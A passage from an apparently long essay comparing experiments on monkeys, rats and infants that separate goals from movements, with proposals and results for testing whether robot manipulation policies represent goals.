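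To tell whether a neuron represents the goal of taking food or the closing of a tool's tips, an experimenter needs a tool that grips food by opening its tips. A neuron that represents taking food should fire as the tips open, while one that tracks closing tips should not. It would also help to record the neuron when the tips close in the same way for another purpose, such as pressing a switch.

### A third pair of pliers

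Two research groups have used pliers to study this in people by measuring how the motor system responds when someone watches an action. A magnetic pulse over the motor cortex makes a muscle in the watcher's hand twitch, and the twitch is larger when the area controlling that muscle is more excitable. People who watch a grasp tend to have larger twitches in the muscles they would use to perform it.

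*Representation of goal and movements without overt motor behavior* (Cattaneo, Caruana and colleagues, 2009) reports recordings from the muscle that brings the thumb across towards the fingers, taken while participants watched an experimenter use normal and reverse pliers. When the pliers opened and closed on nothing, the size of the muscle's twitches followed the experimenter's finger movements. When either tool grasped an object, the twitches grew as the tips took hold of it. The team concluded that the motor cortex represents the goal of an action if there is one, and otherwise the movement.

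The tips closed on the object in both cases, though, so the result is open to Arbib and colleagues' objection. *Grasping with Tools* (Cavallo, Becchio and colleagues, 2011) added the missing condition, in which the tips open to pick up the object. The researchers attached magnets to the tips of a third pair of pliers and covered a mothball in metal foil, so that a person could pick up the ball by opening the pliers against it. The magnets were too weak to pull the ball in, so the tips had to open and touch it. The table shows how large the twitches in the muscles that close a watcher's hand should be, depending on what the motor cortex is following.

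| Pliers | Hand | Tips | If it follows the hand | If it follows the tips | If it follows the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Closes | Close | Large | Large | Large |
| Reverse | Opens | Close | Small | Large | Large |
| Magnet | Opens | Open | Small | Small | Large |

The team showed video clips of all three tools to 22 people and recorded from the thumb muscle and a muscle that moves the index finger. In the index finger muscle, the twitches were larger for normal pliers than for the other two, which matches the column for the hand. In the thumb muscle, they were larger for normal pliers than for magnet pliers but did not differ reliably between normal and reverse pliers. The thumb result agrees with the earlier measurements but not with the conclusion drawn from them. If the responses had followed the goal alone, all three tools should have produced twitches of the same size,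 since the hand picked up the ball every time.

It is less clear what the responses did follow. Cavallo and colleagues favour the hand's movement, partly because the twitches in the index finger muscle shrank as the hand opened on the magnet pliers. They acknowledge that the average response fell steadily from normal to reverse to magnet pliers, which could also mean that the hand and the pliers' tips both contribute. Or the response may depend on how closely an action resembles an ordinary grasp. They cite recordings from mirror neurons in monkeys, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees one. These neurons responded most to the sight of a hand grasping, less to reverse pliers, and least to someone spearing the object with a stick.

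Cattaneo, Maule and colleagues later had participants watch the pliers in a more natural setting (*The motor system resonates to the distal goal of observed actions*). The faster the tips closed, the larger the twitches in the thumb muscle and the smaller those in a muscle that straightens the index finger, whichever pliers they watched. The title attributes this to the goal, but a tip code would also produce a response that rises with the speed of the tips.

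These results don't settle what F5 neurons do, because twitches in a watcher's hand are an indirect measure of a different part of the brain. The direct test would be to record from F5 while the monkey itself uses the magnet pliers.

A two-jaw gripper can hold a mug by closing its jaws around the outside or by opening them against the inside wall. An activation that represents "holding the mug" should be the same in both cases, and should differ when the jaws close in the same way to press a button. An experiment that varies only the shape of the arm, and not how the gripper takes hold, cannot rule out that the activation encodes the movement of the jaw tips rather than the goal.

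### Either hand, or the mouth

Changing the body part alters the movement more than changing the tool does, because the movements share no muscles. *Motor and Visual-Motor Functions of the Premotor Cortex* (Rizzolatti and Gentilucci, 1988) describes a neuron that fired when a monkey took food with its left hand, its right hand or its mouth. It did not fire when the monkey opened and closed its mouth in an emotional reaction, stretched out its arm without grasping, or pushed away something annoying. The neuron roughly passed both halves of the crossed design, though a grimace is not quite the same movement as a bite. *Functional organization of inferior area 6 in the macaque monkey* (Rizzolatti, Camarda and colleagues, 1988) reports that almost all the neurons studied in this region fired for grasping with either hand.

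The timing of their activity also suggests that the grasping neurons do not encode simple movements. To grasp an object, a monkey straightens its fingers to fit around it and then bends them. About 70 per cent of the grasping neurons were active in both phases, so they cannot have represented only one of these movements.

But "taking food" is too broad a description of these neurons, because three-quarters of the grasping neurons responded best to a particular grip. One fired strongly when the monkey picked something up between thumb and index finger, but not when it used its whole hand. The neuron also didn't fire when the monkey used its index finger to get food out of a small hole, so it cannot have represented getting food. It represented something more like pinching. Rizzolatti and Gentilucci propose that the region holds a *vocabulary of motor acts*, with entries such as grasping, holding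 and tearing, many of them for a specific grip.

A claim that some activity "stays the same across movements" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which movements. The pinching neuron would look like a goal cell if we compared only the left hand with the right. For the same reason, comparing two robot arms that use the same gripper in the same way is a weak test of a policy. In a better test, the robot would also push the can into the basket or tip it in from a tray.

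Rizzolatti and Gentilucci found these neurons by offering monkeys food and objects and watching what they did. They concede that this method is subjective, but argue that an experimenter who trains a monkey to make one fixed hand movement will never discover that the neuron also fires for mouth movements. A strict experiment makes sense later, once there is a hypothesis to test.

*Grasping actions and social interaction* reports that when researchers inactivated F5, monkeys shaped their hands badly on the way to an object but grasped it correctly once they had touched it. This is causal evidence that F5 contributes to preparing the grasp, but it is of a weaker kind, because the inactivation only disrupted the action and did not redirect it.

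### Turning the wrist

The experiments described so far test whether a neuron's response stays the same or changes. In *Muscle and Movement Representations in the Primary Motor Cortex*, Kakei, Hoffman and Strick (1999) measured how much the response changes, and worked out beforehand what each result would mean.

In one experiment, a monkey learned to hold a handle and steer a cursor to one of eight targets by moving its wrist. It did this with its palm facing down, facing up, and halfway between. To move the cursor up, it had to bend its wrist back when its palm faced down and the other way when its palm faced up.

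Many neurons in the motor cortex have a *preferred direction*, the direction of movement for which they fire most. If a neuron's firing depends on the direction of movement in space, its preferred direction should stay the same when the forearm turns by 180 degrees. If its firing depends on the angle of the joint, its preferred direction should also turn by 180 degrees. The prediction for a neuron whose firing depends on muscle activity is harder to derive, so the team measured it by recording the muscles that drove the wrist. The muscles' preferred directions turned by between 46 and 90 degrees, with an average of 71.

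Kakei, Hoffman and Strick compared these predictions with 88 neurons in the primary motor cortex that had a preferred direction in all three postures. Two years later, they did the same for 65 neurons in the ventral premotor cortex, the region that includes F5 (*Direction of action is represented in the ventral premotor cortex*, 2001).

| What the neuron seemed to follow | Primary motor cortex | Ventral premotor cortex |
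|---|---|---|
| Direction in space | 44 | 61 |
| Muscles or joint | 28 | 4 |
| No consistent pattern | 16 | 0 |

In the primary motor cortex, the preferred directions of the 28 neurons in the middle row turned by 70 degrees on average, almost exactly as much as those of the muscles. Neurons that followed direction in space changed their activity earlier in the premotor cortex, about 124 milliseconds before the movement, compared with 97 in the primary motor cortex. This fits the idea that the brain starts with a direction in space and converts it into commands for muscles. The conversion seems to be gradual, since 27 of the 44 spatial neurons in the primary motor cortex fired more or less strongly depending on the posture, even though their preferred direction hardly changed. All of these neurons came from one monkey that had practised the task for more than eight years.

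A neuron that encodes direction in space does not necessarily encode a goal. In the task used by Kakei and colleagues, when the monkey moved its hand up, the cursor also moved up, towards a target at the top of the screen. They state that the task could not separate the direction of the hand, the direction of the cursor and the final result. Their premotor neurons could therefore be goal cells, or tip cells with the cursor as the tip.

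The method transfers well to robots. If an arm is remounted with its base turned by 90 degrees and the camera is left in place, the preferred direction of an activation that follows joint angles should turn with the base, while that of an activation that follows the camera image should stay the same. Turning the camera instead distinguishes activations that follow the image from those that follow directions in the room. The researcher can calculate these predictions before looking at any activations, and an intermediate value, like the muscles' 71 degrees, would be a reason to look for a code that nobody had considered.

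### The same place or the same turn

The designs above require access to the system's internals, but psychologists studying learning in rats developed others that use behaviour alone. The oldest uses a maze shaped like a plus sign. A rat starts at the end of the south arm, runs to the centre, turns left and finds food at the end of the west arm. It may have learned to go to that place, or just to turn left. To find out, the experimenter starts the rat from the north arm. The rat will turn right and go west again if it learned the place, or turn left and go east if it learned the turn.

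Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946), in *Studies in Spatial Learning II*, compared how easily rats learn to go to a place and how easily they learn to make a particular turn. Both groups started sometimes from one end of the maze and sometimes from the other. One group always found food in the same place, so the rats had to turn different ways depending on where they started. The other group always found it by turning the same way, so its location changed with the starting point. All eight rats in the first group learned within eight trials, but five of the eight in the second group still hadn't learned after 72. For a while this looked like proof that rats naturally learn places, but other laboratories got different results. Restle (1957), in *Discrimination of Cues in Mazes*, argued that rats use whatever cues the maze and the room make informative, and that neither kind of learning is more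 basic.

Packard and McGaugh (1996) showed that the same rat can learn both where the goal is and which way to turn. In *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate Nucleus with Lidocaine Differentially Affects Expression of Place and Response Learning*, they trained rats from one arm of a maze and tested them from the opposite arm on days 8 and 16. Just before each test, they injected saline or lidocaine into either the hippocampus, which is important for memory of places, or the caudate nucleus, which is important for habits. Lidocaine is an anaesthetic that briefly silences a small region of the brain.

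| Injection before the test | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Saline | Went to the same place | Made the same turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No clear preference | Made the same turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Went to the same place | Went to the same place |

Rats given saline shifted from going to the place to repeating the turn as training went on. The bottom-right result is the most informative. On day 16 the rats were turning by habit, but when the caudate nucleus was inactivated they went to the food's location again. They still knew where the food was, but that knowledge had stopped controlling what they did. On day 8, rats without a working hippocampus had no turning habit to use instead.

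A system that behaves as if it had only a motor pattern may therefore still represent the goal. The behavioural test shows which of the two controls behaviour, but finding out whether the other is also present requires an intervention. Unlike the inactivation of F5, the intervention here replaced one orderly behaviour with another.

The equivalent test for a robot arm is to start it on the other side of the target, so that it has to move in the opposite direction to reach it. The joint replayer from the mug example would move away from the target, while the coordinate seeker would reach it. Packard and McGaugh's results suggest running the test on copies of the policy saved at different points in training, since the result may change. They also suggest switching off parts of the network during the test to see whether the arm goes somewhere sensible instead.

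When a rat in the maze goes to the same place from either arm, the result rules out only a fixed turn. The rat may be heading for the food or for the spot where the food used to be, as the coordinate seeker does. It may not even have learned a place, because always running west would work equally well. Sliding the whole maze sideways across the room would separate place from compass direction, but it would not test the rat's interest in the food.

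### Making the outcome worthless

*Outcome devaluation* directly tests whether an animal acts to get an outcome. The experimenter changes how much the animal wants the outcome, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether it still performs the action. If the animal acts to get the outcome, it should stop when it no longer wants it.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. Away from the lever, the researchers then paired one of the two kinds with an injection that made the rats ill, so that the rats came to dislike those pellets. When the researchers returned the rats to the lever, those that had come to dislike the pellets from the lever pressed less than those that had come to dislike the other kind.

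Two details make this convincing. The lever produced no pellets during the final test, so the rats could not learn then that pressing led to something unpleasant. They had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the pellet. Both groups had also been ill, so sickness or a general loss of appetite cannot explain why one group pressed less.

A small calculation shows why the test needs both. Suppose that a rat doesn't think about pellets at all, and just keeps a running value *Q* for pressing. After each press it updates this value according to the reward *r*:

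*Q* ← *Q* + α(*r* − *Q*),

where α sets the speed of learning. Let *Q* be 1 after training and α be 0.1. In the final test *r* is always 0, so after ten presses *Q* has fallen to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. It falls by the same amount in both groups, because the illness never entered the formula. A rat that represents the outcome instead works out the value of pressing from what pressing leads to:

*V*(press) = Σ P(*o* | press) *u*(*o*),

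where *o* is a possible outcome and *u*(*o*) is how much the rat currently wants it. If every press used to bring a pellet, and the pellet's value has dropped from 1 to −1, then the value of pressing drops from 1 to −1 before the rat has touched the lever again. Only the second kind of rat produces a difference between the groups.

Practice can turn goal-directed behavior into habit. Adams (1982), in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave some rats 100 rewarded presses and others 500. Devaluation reduced pressing after 100 presses, but after 500 the rats kept pressing for pellets they no longer liked. To explain this shift, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) propose in *Uncertainty-Based Competition Between Prefrontal and Dorsolateral Striatal Systems for Behavioral Control* that the brain estimates an action's value in two ways, by predicting its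 outcome and by keeping a running value from past rewards, and uses whichever estimate is more reliable at the time. The running value is unreliable at first but improves with experience, so habits take over in familiar, stable situations.

Extended training does not always produce this shift. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits: Five Failures in Experimental Habit Induction*, de Wit and colleagues (2018) report failing to produce it in people. In *Choice and Contingency in the Development of Behavioral Autonomy During Instrumental Conditioning*, Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) found that rats with two actions to choose from, each earning a different food, remained sensitive to devaluation after long training, while rats with only one action did not. Training on four layouts instead of one made a similar difference for the robots.

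How to devalue an outcome for an artificial policy depends on whether the policy has a reward model. A planner such as PlaNet has one, so the researcher can lower the score it gives the outcome and check whether the agent immediately changes its plans without further training. A behaviour-cloned policy has no reward model, so the researcher can only change what the policy observes. For example, the researcher could add to the instruction that the soup has spoiled and should stay out of the basket, while leaving the can and the basket where they were in training.

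The controls used with rats also apply to robots. The free pellets correspond to a second object on the table. If the instruction rules out the milk instead of the soup, the robot should still put the soup in the basket. Experimenters also need to know that the devaluation worked. With rats, they check that the animals refuse the pellets when offered them. With a robot, they can check whether the same words have any effect in a task where the policy has no strong routine. Without this check, a failure is ambiguous. When π0.5 carried out a task it had been told not to do, it may have been acting out of something like habit, or the word "not" may never have affected its actions in any task.

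## Learning a goal from a demonstrator with a different body

A policy trained on demonstrations learns from what someone else did, unlike the rats in the devaluation experiments, which learned from their own rewards. When people record demonstrations by steering the robot itself, the robot can repeat every movement exactly. But a robot with a two-jaw gripper cannot copy the five fingers of a person doing the same task in a video. It has to learn something more abstract, which might be the path of the hand, the result, or the intention behind it. Infants have a milder version of this problem when they watch adults, because their arms are shorter and their hands weaker. Developmental psychologists have found ways to tell what infants learn from a demonstration.

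### The movement, the result or the intention

Psychologists use *imitation*, in its narrow sense, to mean reproducing a demonstrator's movements, and *emulation* to mean reproducing the result with one's own movements. If someone carrying two bags opens a door with an elbow, a learner who imitates will also use an elbow, while one who emulates will probably use a hand. If the door won't open, there is no result to emulate, and the learner has to infer what the person was trying to do. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* adds that observers may also use invisible causes, such as gravity.

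Behaviour cloning trains a policy by imitation in the narrow sense, because it scores the policy by how closely its movements match the recorded ones. The resulting policy may still emulate, as the mug seeker does.

Many laboratories have repeated an experiment that separates the path of a reach from its target. Infants watched an actor repeatedly reach for one of two toys until they lost interest. The experimenter then swapped the toys' positions. In some tests the actor's arm followed the old path to the other toy, and in others it followed a new path to the original toy. Infants tend to look longer at what seems new to them. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the actor grasped the other toy, so they had apparently encoded the reach by its target more than by its path. They did not show this pattern when an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy, and six-month-olds did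 not show it for a mechanical claw.

Swapping the soup can and the milk carton tests a robot in the same way that swapping toys tests an infant. The toy swap shows that the infant distinguishes the toy from the place where it stood, but not whether the infant thinks the actor wanted to hold the toy, move it or hand it over. Looking times also measure only how infants encode an action they see, not what they would do themselves. Experience with their own bodies seems to help infants recognise an actor's target. Three-month-olds who had practised picking things up with sticky mittens looked longer when an actor changed targets, while those without practice did not. But the mittens also gave the infants new things to watch, so the movement itself may not have made the difference.

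### Finishing what an adult failed to do

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, showed some infants only failed attempts at an action. He tested forty 18-month-olds, in four groups of ten, with five unfamiliar toys, such as a dumbbell that came apart and a loop that fitted over a prong. One group watched an experimenter succeed three times with each toy. Another watched the experimenter fail three times with each toy, for example by dropping the loop too far to the left of the prong, then too far to the right, then below it. A third group watched the experimenter handle the toys without attempting the result, and the fourth saw no demonstration. Each infant then had 20 seconds with each toy.

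| What the infants saw | Trials in which they produced the result |
|---|---|
| Three successes | 38 of 50 |
| Three failures | 40 of 50 |
| Handling without an attempt | 10 of 50 |
| No demonstration | 12 of 50 |

The infants who saw only failures could not have copied a result, because they never saw one. They also went straight to the right action instead of first repeating the mistakes, and took about as long as the infants who had seen it done properly.

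A behaviour-cloned policy might pass part of this test without representing any goal. Suppose the three drops missed the prong by 3 cm to the left, 3 cm to the right and 3 cm below. Training with a squared-error loss pulls the policy towards their average, which is only 1 cm below the prong. The policy would then do better than its demonstrator because the errors partly cancel. A robot version of the test should therefore use failures that all miss on the same side, so that their average misses too.

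The dumbbell raises a different problem because the experimenter pulled at the ends but let one hand slip off. An infant who merely copied the pull might separate the halves if its own hands held on. To address this, Meltzoff's second experiment showed thirty infants a person failing to pull the dumbbell apart, and thirty others a device with mechanical pincers that made closely matched movements and slipped off in the same way. Eighteen infants in the first group pulled the dumbbell apart, but only three in the second did, although both groups had watched equally attentively.

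Meltzoff concludes that 18-month-olds understand people, but not inanimate objects, in terms of goals. The infants may instead have failed to match the pincers to their own hands. If so, they lacked a mapping between the two bodies, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether they could represent a goal. The same ambiguity arises when a robot learns nothing from videos of people.

### The lamp and the forehead

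In an earlier experiment by Meltzoff, an adult leaned forward and lit a lamp by pressing it with their forehead. A week later, about two-thirds of the 14-month-olds who had watched did the same, although using a hand would have been easier. In *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, Gergely, Bekkering and Király asked whether infants copy such an odd movement only when the demonstrator seems to have chosen it. The demonstrator's hands were free in one condition, and in the other she pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands.

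In the version published in 2002, 69 per cent of infants copied the head touch when the demonstrator's hands were free, and 21 per cent did when she was holding a blanket. Gergely and colleagues argue that the infants reasoned about her choice of means. She had to use her head while holding the blanket, but infants with free hands did not. If she used her head when her hands were free, doing so might have some advantage. On this account, the infants understood both her goal and why she pursued it that way.

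Paulus and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation based on posture. Infants who bend down to touch the lamp with their heads usually put their hands on the table to steady themselves. They may copy the movement more readily when the demonstrator's posture matches their own, which it did only when her hands were free. To separate the two explanations, the team had a demonstrator either hold her free hands in the air or rest her hands on the table with a ball under each, so that they were occupied. Infants copied less often when her hands were in the air and more often when they were on the table, as the posture explanation predicts. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, reply that other explanations fit these results too.

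Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) suspected in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* that the blanket simply distracted the infants. They repeated the two original conditions and added two more. In one, the demonstrator wrapped herself up five minutes earlier so the infants could get used to the sight. In the other, her hands were free, but she put two boxes with red smiley faces on the table. The table shows whether each explanation predicts much or little copying.

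| Condition | Reasoning about means | Matching posture | Distraction | Infants who copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands free | Much | Much | Much | 10 of 14 |
| Wrapped in a blanket | Little | Little | Little | 4 of 14 |
| Wrapped, but already familiar | Little | Little | Much | 11 of 15 |
| Hands free, with smiley faces | Much | Much | Little | 8 of 15 |

The familiar blanket condition is the most informative because the demonstrator's hands were as occupied as before, yet most infants copied her. The smiley-face result is inconclusive because it did not differ reliably from either original condition.

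Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, found no reliable difference between demonstrations with visible hands and those with covered hands in two studies with 63 children. But their demonstrator did not pretend to be cold, and one of the groups had only ten children, so the studies could have missed a real effect. Infants may sometimes reason about means, but the lamp experiment is no longer good evidence that they do.

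A researcher might try the same thing on a robot by training it on videos in which a person's hands are free or full. Filling the person's hands changes how the video looks as well as the reason for the movement. A control video should therefore include an equally noticeable change that leaves the hands free.

### Copying steps that do nothing

All the infants in Beisert and colleagues' experiment also touched the lamp with their hands, so those who copied the head touch had not missed the easier way to light it. Similarly, in Meltzoff's experiment, nine of the ten infants who had watched the experimenter handle the toys without attempting the result copied at least one of these pointless actions, such as sliding the loop along the edge of a screen. Only two of the other thirty infants did any of them.

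In a 2005 study by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten, a person showed chimpanzees and children how to use a tool to get a reward out of a puzzle box, and included some steps that contributed nothing. The chimpanzees copied the useless steps when the box was opaque, but mostly left them out when it was transparent and they could see that those steps had no effect. Children aged three and four copied them in both cases. The chimpanzees were emulating when the box was transparent, but the children also got the reward, so it would be odd to conclude that only the chimpanzees understood the goal.

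A robot that reproduces a demonstrator's needless detour could likewise have a goal, because behaviour cloning penalises it for leaving the detour out, whatever else it has learned. He and colleagues measured how closely their cup-grasping policy followed the recorded movement, but in an ordinary scene this measure cannot show whether a policy has a goal. It becomes informative when the recorded movement no longer works, for instance because something blocks the detour. A policy that represents the outcome should then find another way to reach it, provided it has the skill.

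### Neurons that respond to someone else's action

Mirror neurons respond both when a monkey acts and when it watches another individual act, so recording from them seems to be a direct way to observe a goal that two bodies share. If a mirror neuron represents the goal of taking food, it should respond when a monkey's hand, a human hand or a tool takes the food.

Rochat, Caruana and colleagues (2010), in *Responses of mirror neurons in area F5 to hand and tool grasping observation*, tested this with two monkeys that had learned to use pliers. The monkeys watched an experimenter grasp objects by hand or with pliers, or spear food with a stick. Virtually all the neurons that responded to the hand also responded to the pliers, and many responded to the stick. Because the stick does not close on the food, these responses are harder to explain by the closing of a tool's tips. But the hand still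 produced the earliest and strongest responses.

Some mirror neurons also seem to distinguish between goals. *Ventral Premotor and Inferior Parietal Cortices Make Distinct Contribution to Action Organization* (Bonini, Rozzi and colleagues, 2010) describes earlier work by Fogassi and others on a region of the parietal cortex, further back in the brain. When a monkey watched an experimenter grasp food, some mirror neurons in this region fired differently depending on whether the experimenter was about to eat the food or place it in a container. Bonini and colleagues recorded from the parietal cortex and F5 in the same monkeys, and found that mirror neurons in the two areas had similar properties.

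In Bonini and colleagues' version of the task, however, the container was on the table only when the experimenter was going to place the food. They treat the container as a cue that let the monkey predict the next action. But a neuron that responded to the sight of the container would produce the same difference without representing the experimenter's intention. Ruling this out would require having the container present in both conditions and signaling the next action some other way.

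Mirror neurons often don't respond to a mimed grasp with no object, even though the hand moves in much the same way, and researchers have also used this to argue that the neurons respond to goals. The argument is circular if the neurons were selected for not responding to miming. Bonini and colleagues, following criteria from 1996, did not count a neuron as a mirror neuron if it responded to mimed actions. A researcher who picks out "goal activations" in a policy because they stay the same under some change can make the same mistake, and should test them on a change that wasn't used to select them.

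### An association instead of a goal

A neuron could respond to two bodies without representing a goal if it has come to associate sights or movements that tend to occur together. *The ontogenetic origins of mirror neurons* (Cook, 2012) argues that mirror neurons acquire their properties in this way. When a monkey watches its own hand grasp something, the sight and the motor command occur together, and after enough repetitions the sight alone activates the neurons involved in the command. Cook's main evidence comes from neurons in F5 that respond when a monkey sees someone use a stick or pliers. Experimenters had spent two months before the recordings using these tools to pass food to the monkeys, so the sight of a tool had regularly predicted that the monkey would soon grasp food.

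Defenders of a goal code can reply that the monkey associates the tool with the goal of grasping, and that this goal then activates the motor neurons. Cook points out that the neurons should then respond at least as strongly to a hand as to a tool, but some responded less to hands than to tools, or not to hands at all. Rochat and colleagues found the strongest responses to hands, which fits the reply better. Their monkeys had used pliers themselves, which may explain part of the difference. Both kinds of neuron may also exist.

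If a robot's training data shows every task in both human videos and robot recordings, the policy can learn to pair a particular image of a human hand with a particular gripper movement. A stronger test includes some tasks only in the human videos, then has the robot perform them. The policy has no robot recordings of those tasks, so it cannot have learned the pairing directly.

### Whether the code is the same

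A neuron that responds both when a monkey grasps and when it watches a person grasp need not carry the same information in both cases. In *Corticospinal mirror neurons*, Kraskov, Philipp and colleagues (2014) recorded mirror neurons that send signals from the cortex towards the spinal cord. Of 25 in area F5, 11 fired more than usual in both cases, while 14 fired more when the monkey grasped but less when it watched. In the primary motor cortex, 38 fired more in both cases and 27 fired more during grasping but less during watching. The team suggests that the drop in firing helps the monkey keep still while it watches. A system that read these neurons the same way in both cases could easily misinterpret them.

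Pomper, Shams and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the neural code for performing an action is shared with observing it, in *Non-shared coding of observed and executed actions prevails in macaque ventral premotor*. Three identical-looking objects sat on a turntable. One could only be lifted, one only twisted and one only shifted sideways, and a coloured light showed which action was required. Two monkeys performed the actions and also watched a person perform them. The team recorded 177 mirror neurons and divided each action into 12 periods, giving 2,124 neuron-period combinations.

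In 458 of these combinations, a neuron's firing distinguished the three actions that the monkey saw. In 184 of those, it did not distinguish the monkey's own actions. How many of the rest used a shared code depends on the definition. Under a strict definition, the neuron had to fire at the same rate for each action whether the monkey saw it or performed it, and only 6 per cent of the 458 qualified, no more than chance would produce. Under a looser one, which required only the same most or least preferred action, 18 per cent qualified, which is more than chance would produce. Neurons that shared a code at one moment usually changed it at another, and by either of two criteria only two or three neurons used the shared code throughout.

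The team also fitted simple classifiers to the combined activity of all 177 neurons. A classifier fitted to the actions the monkey watched identified them with up to 100 per cent accuracy. A classifier fitted to the monkey's own actions identified the watched actions with only 50 to 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The neurons clearly encoded what the person was doing, but mostly in a different way from when the monkey did it.

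This is strong evidence against the idea that these neurons represent a watched action as if the monkey were performing it. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they represent goals, because the monkey sat opposite the person. When the person shifted an object to their own right, it moved to the monkey's left. A neuron that represented "object on the monkey's left" would have responded both when the monkey shifted the object left and when the person shifted it right, because these opposite actions had the same outcome. Pomper and colleagues suggest that mirror neurons track progress towards a goal from the observer's viewpoint.

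The same mismatch can arise between a robot's camera view and a video of a person filmed from the front. Before concluding that a policy uses different codes for the two bodies, a researcher should film both from the same side or check whether the codes match after swapping left and right.

### Similarity between watching and acting in a robot

*Embodied Representation Alignment with Mirror Neurons* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made the equivalent comparison between two networks. One was trained to match videos with descriptions of the actions they showed. The other was a policy that controlled a simulated robot arm in 18 kinds of task. The networks had learned separately and their activations were not directly comparable, so the team fitted a linear map to each network to convert its activations into common coordinates.

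They fitted the maps by *contrastive learning*, which brings matching examples together and pushes others apart. Let *s*ᵢⱼ be the similarity between video *i* and robot run *j* after mapping, where 1 is the highest possible value. For each video, the loss in one direction is

−log [exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/τ)],

where τ sets how sharply the loss separates close competitors. A second term does the same starting from each robot run. Suppose there are only two runs and τ is 0.1, the team's usual setting. If the matching run has a similarity of 0.9 and the other 0.7, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss about 0.13. If both have the same similarity, the fraction is 0.5 and the loss about 0.69.

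For held-out examples, the nearest neighbour belonged to the same action more than 60 per cent of the time. The similarity appeared early in training and was higher in runs where the robot succeeded than in runs where it failed. Because the networks had not yet been trained to agree, Zhu and colleagues suggest that both were converging on a common description of the world.

The two sets of activations could also be similar because both contain a label for the instruction, such as "open the top drawer". The policy receives the instruction as an input, and the video network learns to associate videos with text. A linear map could find this label and produce high similarity even if the policy used the label only to select a stored path. To rule this out, the researcher would have to compare runs with the same instruction but different outcomes, or give the policy no informative instruction.

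The team then trained both networks together, adding the contrastive loss to their usual losses so that training itself encouraged the similarity. The robot's average success rose from 85.3 to 88.8 per cent. The largest gains were in tasks that demand precision, such as putting shapes through matching holes, where success rose from 49 to 67 per cent, but success fell by four points in two other tasks. The average gain depended on how the team matched videos with runs. Pairing those that shared an instruction gave 88.8 per cent, while pairing them by the general kind of task, so that opening the top drawer matched opening the bottom one, gave only 85.7.

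These results show that a policy can benefit from sharing a representation with a network that processes videos, but not that the shared representation encodes a goal. The contrastive loss rewarded similarity, so finding similarity on the same kind of examples is unsurprising. Similarity on tasks or bodies that the loss had never covered would be stronger evidence. The experiment also did not test transfer between bodies, because the videos showed the same kind of robot arm that the policy controlled. Similarity was higher in successful runs, but this does not establish that it would predict such transfer, because difficult scenes could lower both similarity and success.

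### What success with a new body rules out

The most direct test is to have the policy control a different robot. Success is strong evidence that the policy doesn't represent the task as joint commands. In the mug example, a longer forearm was enough to make the policy that replayed joint commands miss. But a policy that has stored the hand's path will still reach the mug, because a new arm can follow the same path with different joint movements.

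Suppose a policy that seeks the mug succeeds on the new arm 80 per cent of the time, a path replayer also 80 per cent, and a joint replayer 2 per cent. With these invented rates, one success multiplies the odds of the mug seeker over the joint replayer by 40 but leaves its odds over the path replayer unchanged. If someone also moves the mug, and the path replayer's rate drops to 2 per cent while the mug seeker's stays at 80, a success multiplies the mug seeker's odds over the path replayer by 40 too.

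Success on a new arm can be weaker evidence than it seems that a policy learned more than joint commands. Many policies, including the one Zhu and colleagues used, output a position for the gripper, and separate software works out how the joints should turn. Such a policy never had joint commands to learn, and if it works on a new arm, much of that success is due to the software.

Moving the target can show that a policy repeats a fixed path, but not that it shifts the path along with the target. Detecting the second case calls for a new body that cannot follow the old path. For example, a gripper can approach a mug from the side and take it by the handle, while a suction cup may have to come down from above. As with the inverted gripper, the policy first needs practice with the suction cup. The researcher can train it on other tasks, such as moving boxes and plates, and check that it has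 mastered them. If the policy then lifts the mug from above without having seen a demonstration of that, it has not merely transferred the gripper's path.

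## Testing a policy by its behaviour when the situation changes

Moving an object on the table or changing the instruction can reveal as much about what a policy has learned as testing it on a new body, provided that the old movement no longer works after the change. Neither change requires the new hardware and extra training that a new body does.

### Changes that require a different action

If someone rewords the instruction or repaints the soup can, a stored movement still puts the soup in the basket. Success then shows that the policy tolerates new words or colours, but a joint replayer would succeed too. Chen and colleagues call these *nuisance* changes, and they call a change *counterfactual* if it alters the action that the task requires. Let *A*(*s*, ℓ) be the action required by scene *s* and instruction ℓ. A change to *s*′ and ℓ′ is counterfactual when

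*A*(*s*′, ℓ′) ≠ *A*(*s*, ℓ).

In LIBERO, the test scenes differ from the training scenes only by tiny shifts in the objects' starting positions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) therefore built a harder version, *LIBERO-PRO*, which changes the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of instructions, the task itself or the surroundings. Chen and colleagues tested two VLAs on four of these changes. The table gives the percentage of successful trials, averaged over the four groups of LIBERO tasks.

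| Change | Kind | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 96 | 93 |
| Reworded instruction | Nuisance | 96 | 92 |
| Objects that look different | Nuisance | 87 | 77 |
| Objects that trade places | Counterfactual | 27 | 1 |
| A different task | Counterfactual | 26 | 20 |

π0.5 nearly always succeeds when the old movement still works and usually fails when it doesn't. Averaging over the four changes would hide this difference behind a score of 59 per cent, which sounds like moderate robustness.

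### Three tests and what to record

The experimenter begins with scenes in which the policy reliably succeeds, because a failure after a change means little if the policy also fails without it. The experimenter can then make three counterfactual changes: move the target to an empty spot, swap it with another object, or leave the scene alone and request a different object. Before running anything, the experimenter should write down where each candidate policy would send the gripper.

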